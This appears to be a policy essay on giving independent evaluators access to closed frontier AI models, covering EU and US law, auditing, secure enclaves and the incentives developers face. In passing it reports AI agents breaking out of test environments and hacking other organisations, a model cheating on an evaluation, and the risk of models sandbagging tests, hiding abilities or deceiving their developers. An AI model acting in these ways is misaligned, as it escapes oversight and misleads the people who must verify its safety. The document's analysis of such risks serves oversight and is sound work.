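The Commission's first cases are likely to concern the summer's incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described the AI Office's inquiries in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. So far the Commission has only requested information from both companies, and a spokesperson said it was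 assessing their replies. It has therefore not yet used its power to demand access to their models in these cases.

It may have trouble doing so. The AI Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing, so some legal experts doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers models that a company is still testing, the AI Office will have difficulty examining them during the period when METR and Apollo most want outsiders present.

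The United States has no comparable federal law, and an access duty created by a president's order can be withdrawn as quickly as a company's promise. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). An order Trump issued in 2026 sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities, with voluntary help from industry.

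The SAFE AI Act, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer, would go much further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Because a company would not have invited these evaluators, it could hardly respond to a critical report by declining to invite them back. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But as of 4 December it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It indicates what some legislators want, but a company deciding how much to share need not plan around it yet.

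### Evaluators and auditors whom companies choose

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the code's safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators assess each model, unless the model is as safe as one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include activations, unedited reasoning text and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The summary also lists gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output.

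The standard of "appropriate" access in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) could mean black-box access for a model that poses little new risk and white-box access for one that might deceive its testers. Under the code, appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art. If so, each developer that voluntarily gives evaluators deeper access makes it a little harder for the others to defend shallow access as appropriate. A developer that knows this has some reason to give less access.

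Industry bodies called the code's external assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but most of their outside tests from early 2026 with published lengths lasted only days, far short of the code's 20 business days. The Commission could not issue fines then, so tests since August should give a better idea of whether the threat of fines makes a difference.

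Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company is meeting its obligations under the Act and assesses its internal controls for doing so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work.

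The Illinois law addresses the same conflict of interest that affects bond ratings. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and no payment may depend on the audit's results. However, the developer still selects and pays the auditor, so the auditor can still hope for repeat business. Accenture, which does work for Anthropic, is also a major user of Anthropic's products. Whether that would count as a forbidden financial interest may depend on how Illinois interprets the phrase.

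The developer must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published under the Act. These materials probably include test records and internal procedures. They need not include weights or activations, because the auditor's task is to check the company's compliance, which often doesn't require examining the model's internals. If a company's framework requires it to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, for example, the auditor can confirm from the records that staff ran the test and acted on the result. Finding out whether the model deliberately underperformed on the test would require the kind of access that METR and Apollo seek, and the auditor may have no right to it.

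The audit also depends on what the company has promised. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the subjects that each company's safety framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. But each company writes its own framework, so a company that makes vague commitments may pass the audit more easily than one that makes demanding commitments.

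Outsiders will see only part of the report. According to a fact sheet from the software reseller Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five more years, but no state body has an explicit right to it, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so members of the public cannot sue under it if they suspect that the redactions hide a danger.

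California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require no independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. They concentrate on what companies must write down:

- In California, large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.
- In New York, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The law has no whistleblower provisions.

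California requires large developers to state in their reports on new models how far they involved outside evaluators. A company can comply by stating that it involved none, much as researchers can satisfy medical journals by declaring that they will not share their drug-trial data. The statement at least makes the refusal visible. Employees may also reveal things no evaluator was invited to see, because the California law lets them sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting a danger, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois adds an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee who used it.

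AI auditors may face technical difficulties as much as legal ones. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A financial auditor can compare accounts with bank records, but nobody yet has an equally dependable way to check that a model is not hiding its abilities. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, and the profession has until 2028 to develop adequate ones.

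### The White House Accord

Federal policy has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Microsoft, whose chief executive had supported embedded evaluators that month, was not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

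1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

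The third layer brings in an outsider, and the fourth gives that outsider someone to report to besides the managers under review. Both would help an evaluator whose findings were unwelcome. But the accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The accord does state that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

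The agreement originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

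The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December date by signing a contract, even if the contract lets the auditor see very little. OpenAI has already presented its four pilots as fulfilling the accord, despite their narrow terms. Under the Illinois law, however, a company that hired an auditor and then withheld the necessary records would risk a fine.

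The accord also does not specify who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter requirements, but the problem is real, because a consulting firm, a cybersecurity assessor and METR could all call their work an external audit while examining quite different things. Readers could tell these audits apart if the companies published their contracts, or at least the scope of each audit, but the reported commitments do not require them to.

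Congress may make some of this outside scrutiny mandatory. DLA Piper cites a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, as another example of lawmakers considering independent audits. For now, Illinois is the only American state that requires AI developers to undergo such audits.

### A legal right for researchers

None of these measures lets a university researcher apply to study a closed model, but an EU law lets researchers apply for data from social media companies. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use the data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and to check whether the company's countermeasures work.

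Until the EU's Act took effect, researchers depended on the access that platforms chose to offer. Twitter had let academics collect large numbers of posts free of charge. In February 2023, a few months after Musk bought the company, it announced that it would end free access to its data interface. It later offered large customers packages starting at about $42,000 a month, which few research groups could afford. The EU had already adopted the Act, but its duties did not apply to the largest platforms until late August. Meta closed an important tool after those duties took effect.

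Meta had offered CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* used it to publish daily lists of the most popular links, which right-wing commentators often dominated. His article *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (2021) describes how Meta's executives then argued over the tool. Some thought the lists were misleading because they measured reactions and comments, not how many people saw a post. Meta shut CrowdTangle down in August 2024, about a year after the Act's duties had begun to apply. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was open to academics and non-profit researchers but not to most news organisations. Meta said the new tool had better data, but whether or not that was its only reason, the people who had produced the most embarrassing findings lost their access.

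Under Article 40, researchers can ask a platform directly for data that are already public, such as posts and the number of reactions to them. Since 29 October 2025, when detailed rules took effect, they can also get internal data if a regulator approves. This can include information about how the platform recommends content or what the company learned from testing a new feature.

Researchers who want internal data apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, which is Ireland for many large platforms. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also explain why they need the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide.

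If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it may do only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. Unlike a drug company on Vivli, the platform cannot apply its own criteria, and it cannot reject researchers because it expects an adverse finding. But applicants may wait about as long in either system, so a legal right does not remove the delays that discouraged users of trial data.

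Enforcement has been slow. In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable information. That December it fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, the first penalty under the Act. One of the three violations was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that banned them from collecting public data automatically. The fine also covered misleading account badges and a poor archive of advertisements, so the total does not show the penalty for obstructing researchers alone.

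The X decision came more than two years after the duty began and concerned the simpler route, which covers publicly visible data. Disputes over internal data will be harder because platforms can object on grounds of trade secrets as well as inconvenience. Researchers who applied for internal data when that route opened had to wait for approval before starting their analysis, so few can have finished a study.

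Article 40 applies to an AI company only if it runs a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as very large. Even then, researchers can ask only for data that help them study the service's risks in the EU. They might learn how often a chatbot inside a social network gives children dangerous advice, but the law gives them no general right to the model's weights.

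## What the cases share, where AI differs, and which incentives would change developers' choices

When independent researchers have no legal right of access to a closed AI model, its developer mostly decides what they can see. The best guide to how developers will choose is the record of companies that have already opened their data or models to outside scrutiny.

| Case | What prompted it | Who chose the scrutineer | What outsiders saw | Who controlled publication | Use | Known cost to the firm |
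|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSK's request system, 2013 | Fraud cases and expected European rules | A committee GSK set up | Patient-level data | The researchers | 757 proposals and 129 published projects by April 2024, for all companies on the platform it grew into | A reanalysis contradicted its article on Paxil |
| Medtronic, 2011 | Attack in a journal and a Senate inquiry | Yale, which Medtronic had chosen | All its trial data on Infuse | The review teams | Two reviews, then four outside requests | About $2.5 million, and proof that papers had left out harms |
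| Johnson & Johnson, 2014 | Unclear; the industry's code took effect that year | Yale | Patient-level data from most of its drug trials | The researchers | 215 papers | Running costs |
| Roche, 2013 | Campaign by reviewers and the *BMJ* | The reviewers themselves | Full study reports on Tamiflu | The reviewers | One major review | A weaker case for stockpiling Tamiflu |
| Open weights from Meta and Alibaba | Competition for developers | Nobody; anyone can look | Weights, but usually not training data | The researchers | 15,126 papers used Meta's models and 8,788 used Alibaba's | No way to recall a model |
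| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | A model launch | OpenAI | Final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, reasoning text | OpenAI had to approve METR's article | One evaluation | Publicity about the model's cheating |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face and public pledges | OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints and records | The assessors, after redactions | No reports yet | Criticism of the narrow terms |
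| METR's study of Anthropic, November 2026 | Unclear; it may predate the pledges | Anthropic | Internal test scores, computing records, staff interviews | METR, after redactions | One assessment | Calls for regulation and a subpoena |

### What the cases have in common

Most of the companies that opened confidential records did so after critics or investigators pressured them. Meta and Alibaba are the clearest exceptions, because they published model weights to attract developers. Johnson & Johnson also seems to have acted without a crisis over any one product.

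Even after a crisis, a firm may give outside researchers only limited access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

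Drug companies that shared data gave up any veto over the findings, whereas developers of closed models have tried to keep more control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication after promising evaluators editorial independence in September. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it usually removes only secret details, and that evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large.

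Researchers use assets most when they don't need permission, as with open weights. Johnson & Johnson's archive shows that a system that requires permission can also produce plenty of research if someone outside the company decides on requests and follows up on projects.

No company in the table is known to have lost a product because of scrutiny it invited. The nearest case is Avandia, which left the European market after outsiders raised concerns about the drug, using a register that GSK had to keep under a legal settlement. But companies choose what to open, and they probably choose assets that they expect to withstand scrutiny. Paxil already carried a warning when GSK released its data. The table therefore doesn't show that a company now refusing access would suffer as little harm if it granted it.

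### Where the comparison with drug data breaks down

Drug companies mostly shared data from finished trials of patented products, whereas an AI model's weights are a product in current use, protected mainly by secrecy. The courts are little help once weights are circulating. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta's open models, which people allegedly used for military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

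Regulators had often already seen the trial data or could have demanded them, so a drug company had some idea of how an expert would read its evidence. Few outsiders have examined the internals of a leading closed model, and its developer has less idea of what outsiders might find.

Trial participants also have a moral claim to see their data used, and AI research has no close equivalent. Participants accept risks partly to help future patients, and some of that sacrifice is wasted if nobody uses the data. People whose writing trained a model have claims too, but mostly to payment or privacy. The public has a claim to scrutiny of AI because it is exposed to the risks. That is a good argument for regulation, but it puts less personal pressure on a company than a patient who volunteered for its trial does.

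Studying a large model's internals takes rare skills and a lot of computing power. This limits the number of people a developer would have to vet, but it also means few people notice when a developer refuses access.

Disclosure can also prompt rivals to speed up their research, a risk that is probably greater in AI. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses a laboratory that has proof its model can do something dangerous and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders protect themselves. But dangerous abilities are more common in advanced models, so a rival can infer from the warning that the laboratory may be ahead, and may speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories lose the most when rivals do this, so in Ding's analysis they stay silent more often.

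Ding's main example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. A published evaluation can give rivals a similar hint, which makes Anthropic's heavy redactions of METR's study easier to understand.

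Other differences make sharing more likely in AI. A drug company cannot change a finished trial, but a developer can fix a model before launch if outsiders find a problem early enough. Charnock and colleagues point out that better access also reduces false alarms, in which testers overestimate a model's danger. Models go out of date within months, so a developer could open last year's model at a much lower commercial cost than its current one, although the old weights may still reveal the developer's methods.

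Developers may also be able to offer something less sensitive than internals. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internals they could see, how many questions they could ask, and how much computing capacity they had. They tried three tasks:

- **Measuring bias.** The auditor estimated how differently a simple model treated two groups. More questions and more computing capacity helped more than deeper access.
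- **Catching a faked answer.** The auditor had to spot when a developer reported the model's response to a different question. Access to the internals was decisive.
- **Detecting lies.** The auditor judged whether a language model's reply was a lie. A first look inside the model was crucial, but seeing further layers added little. For kinds of lie that the auditor had not met in training, deeper access sometimes made no difference or hurt.

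For some audits, then, a developer that refuses to show its model's internals could partly make up for it with more queries and computing power. That is unlikely to satisfy an evaluator who suspects deception, the problem that most worries METR and Apollo. The first two tasks used small models that the researchers had built, and the third used open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the amount of querying and computing power needed to replace access to internals may differ for the largest systems.

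### A developer's decision in numbers

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let outsiders study the internals of its newest model. It expects benefits worth 12 from useful research and greater customer trust. Staff time costs 2. A 1 percent chance of a leak costing 1,000 adds an expected cost of 10, and a 10 percent chance of an adverse finding costing 50 adds another 5. The total expected cost is 17, so giving access would lose the developer 5 on average, and it keeps the model closed. The numbers are invented to illustrate how each change in incentives would affect the decision.

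| | Starting case | Secure site | Penalty for refusing | Buyers demand scrutiny | Company can suppress 80% of adverse findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 12 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Staff | -2 | -2 | -2 | -2 | -2 |
| Leak | -10 | -2 | -10 | -10 | -10 |
| Adverse finding | -5 | -5 | -5 | -5 | -1 |
| Result of opening | -5 | +3 | -5 | +1 | -1 |
| Result of refusing | 0 | 0 | -8 | 0 | 0 |
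| Choice | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Closed |

A secure site that cuts the chance of a leak to 0.2 percent turns the loss of 5 into a gain of 3. A penalty of 8 for refusing also makes the developer 3 better off opening than refusing, but only because refusing has become worse, and the risk of a leak is still 1 percent. If thieves could use the model to do serious harm, the public would bear part of that risk, so a government that requires access should also care how secure that access is.

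The developer has to expect to pay the penalty. A fine of 80 that a regulator imposes one time in ten has an expected cost of 8. The FDA has never fined anyone for failing to report trial results, so a company can treat the expected cost of that fine as close to zero.

Developers also differ in what they expect outsiders to find. With either the secure site or the penalty alone, a developer gains from opening its model only if the chance of an adverse finding is below 16 percent. With both, the cut-off rises to 32 percent. A developer that privately suspects a serious problem will therefore be among the last to open its model, even though that model most needs outside scrutiny.

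### What redaction rights do to the sum

Redaction rights make developers more willing to admit outsiders. If the developer in the example can suppress four out of five adverse findings, its expected loss from them falls from 5 to 1. It still stays closed without a secure site, but with one, its gain from opening rises from 3 to 7.

They also make the resulting reports less informative. Before the study, readers think there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a serious problem. If the evaluator always finds a problem that exists and publishes everything, a clean report lowers that chance to zero. If the developer can secretly suppress four in five bad results, 98 of every 100 reports will look clean, but 8 of those 98 will be about models with a serious problem. A clean report then lowers the chance only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. Customers who understand this will give the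 developer little credit for a clean report, so the benefits of 12 would shrink.

Readers lose much less if they know when a company has removed something, so METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions was worth negotiating. Limiting redactions to real secrets also helps, but that limit is hard to enforce because what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters.

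### Making leaks less likely

Secure facilities reduce the largest cost in the example. One approach uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it ran. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds such systems. Anthropic put a model into the enclave and the institute added biology questions. The enclave ran only code that both had approved, so the institute never saw the weights and Anthropic never saw the questions. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

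The model was GPT-2, an old one that anyone can download, and the questions were public too. Beers and Toner think the basic research problems are solved but that the largest models will need significant engineering work. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, but later work summarised in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) lets both sides hide their code. It breaks each program into small pieces and allows the hidden parts to call only approved functions that cannot reach the network.

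Evaluators who need to explore a model freely may do better working in a secure building. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes isolated networks that hold the weights but still allow interpretability research. A limit on outgoing data slows theft. Copying 1,000 gigabytes of weights over the network would take almost three years if only one gigabyte could leave each day.

Technology does not oblige a developer to give outsiders access. In the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the owner could refuse any question. Beers and Toner want legislation to back important projects that owners decline. A secure site also does nothing about adverse findings, and the team that reanalysed Study 329 found that it can make research painfully slow.

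An enclave also cannot erase what evaluators remember. Reuters reports that companies have discussed having staff watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would reduce the risk of secrets reaching a rival. But there are few qualified evaluators, and the ban would make it harder for one team to compare companies, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report.

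### Protecting and paying the people who look

A safe harbour protects people who test models already on sale, but it does not open any new part of a model. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules, and not to suspend their accounts. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had tested whether its image generator copied existing work.

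More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne launched a standard set of such protections that AI companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026).

A researcher testing a model's safeguards looks much like a criminal trying to get past them. Longpre and colleagues suggest having universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Both would take work, but they would burden a developer far less than a leak. A bigger weakness is that a company may keep the power to decide who acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic both did in their 2024 policies on security research.

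Evaluators who work under contract may also need protection, because a company could sue over a report that sank its share price. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, support a carefully limited safe harbour for them but warn against one so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong.

Independent funding would let evaluators speak more freely. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the first money raised through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An evaluator paid from the fund would not depend on the company it was judging. Its reports would be more believable, which would help the developer, but it might also be more willing to publish bad news, which would hurt the developer. A developer may therefore prefer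 to pay its own evaluator unless customers can tell independently funded evaluations from those the developer paid for.

The plan's weak point is control of the fund. If the industry body chose the grantees, developers could still jointly exclude their harshest critics. Funding also doesn't give researchers access, although without funding they may not use the access they have, as happened with shared trial data. Anthropic's *Wellbeing Research Grants*, a $5 million programme to study how AI affects its users' wellbeing, offers both. Anthropic says grantees will work fully independently, but it chose the subject, which is less threatening than whether its models deceive their developers.

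### Making openness pay

Insurers and large customers could raise the benefits of outside scrutiny by demanding it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence. They also want governments to settle which AI risks ordinary insurance policies may exclude, because a business that knows it is uninsured against those risks has more reason to choose an audited model. In the example, the benefits need to rise by more than 5 to change the developer's choice, which seems plausible for a developer that wants to sell to hospitals or armies.

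These conditions would miss some important developers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that not all developers sell to governments, and that some, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not focus on selling to businesses or even on releasing products. They also think insurance suits everyday failures in the use of AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. An insurer can use past claims to price coverage for a chatbot's bad advice, but it has no past claims involving an AI system that escaped its developer's control.

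Public rankings are cheaper to set up. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies, charities, investors and insurers pay for and publish independent assessments of the quantity and quality of AI audits. Some evidence suggests that developers would respond. OpenAI extended its legal protections to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' comparison of seven developers' policies. Drug companies responded similarly to the Good Pharma Scorecard.

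In both cases, though, the changes were to written policies. A ranking of AI developers would need to measure what evaluators received, such as the number of days they had, their level of access and the share of evidence redacted.

Ding's model also gives a reason to be careful about rewarding disclosure. Suppose that 60 percent of the laboratories with proof of a dangerous ability are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the sender of a warning is one of them. A warning is worth 2 to its sender before the cost of preparing it, which varies evenly between 0 and 10. Being chased costs an advanced laboratory 2 and the others 1. Ding's equations then give these results:

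| | Warning worth 2 | Warning worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 10% | 15% |
| Other laboratories that warn | 15% | 22.5% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 50% | 75% |

In the model, a subsidy that raises a warning's value to the laboratory from 2 to 3 produces 50% more warnings, but the rival speeds up more than twice as often. Warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if the laboratory issues them only to prevent one, but large outside rewards can reverse this. A separate, confidential channel makes the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning. This supports letting evaluators report some findings to a regulator, or to those who can fix the problem, before telling the public. The model depends on rivals reacting to hints in public warnings, and nobody has measured how often they do.

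### Making refusal costly

Audits can be voluntary, but a legal duty to have them changes the consequences of refusing. The fullest proposal is again from Brundage and colleagues, who define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for all leading developers. The second relies less on the company's own statements and examines the whole organisation, and they want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, partly because it is hard to prove that a company has left nothing out when, for example, a member of staff could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

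The paper also calls for a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would discourage auditors from being lenient to win repeat business. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. These groups would gain work and influence from an audit requirement, but they also know from experience how weak the present arrangements are.

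Some people who worry about AI think outside evaluation does more harm than good. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that it has ended up helping AI companies. That could happen if a company uses a mild report as an advertisement, or if legislators take voluntary tests as a reason not to act. The danger is greatest when the company chooses the evaluator and can remove findings it dislikes, so this is a stronger objection to weak terms than to evaluation itself.

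Others doubt the evaluators themselves. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. Government testers have problems too. Officials at the American government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026). Admitting several kinds of evaluator would make bias in any one easier to spot.

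A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further than the Illinois law by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with other big companies about the bill, so developers may not all oppose such requirements.

If researchers had a right of access, companies would no longer choose who scrutinises them. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that developers act as gatekeepers and can favour research that suits their priorities or threatens them less commercially. They proposed that policymakers set up an access programme run by an independent intermediary, much as Yale runs one for Johnson & Johnson. The closest precedent is the EU's law on platform data.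 Two campaign groups have already tried to use it to get data from Microsoft on how the public uses its AI assistant, Copilot.

The main objection to a legal right of access is security, because a law that let every qualified researcher obtain model weights would eventually lead to a leak. Letting researchers work only inside the developer's secure systems would address much of this objection. Slow approval is a harder problem. If approval took as long as it can under the EU's platform law, an open model of similar ability might be available to download by the time a researcher got permission to study a closed one. The right would still be useful for answering questions about the closed model's developer, such as whether its safety report was accurate.

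### What developers will offer and what they will not

Developers will probably keep offering access that has little downside for them, such as credits, short tests before launch, weights of models that are not their best, and promises not to sue researchers. Companies that want to convince governments and customers will likely also keep letting a few trusted evaluators do deeper studies, as long as the companies can redact secrets. If enclaves become practical for large models, more developers should be willing to let outsiders run approved experiments on the models' internals.

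Four kinds of access will probably need a legal duty:

- study of a current flagship's internals by researchers whom the developer did not choose
- publication of adverse findings that the developer would rather redact
- inspection of models that a company uses internally and never plans to sell
- access that continues after a critical report

In each case the developer bears most of the burden while others get most of the benefit. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. A developer with a sound model might welcome such a check, but one that suspected a problem would have every reason to refuse unless the penalty for refusing exceeded the damage it expected from the check.
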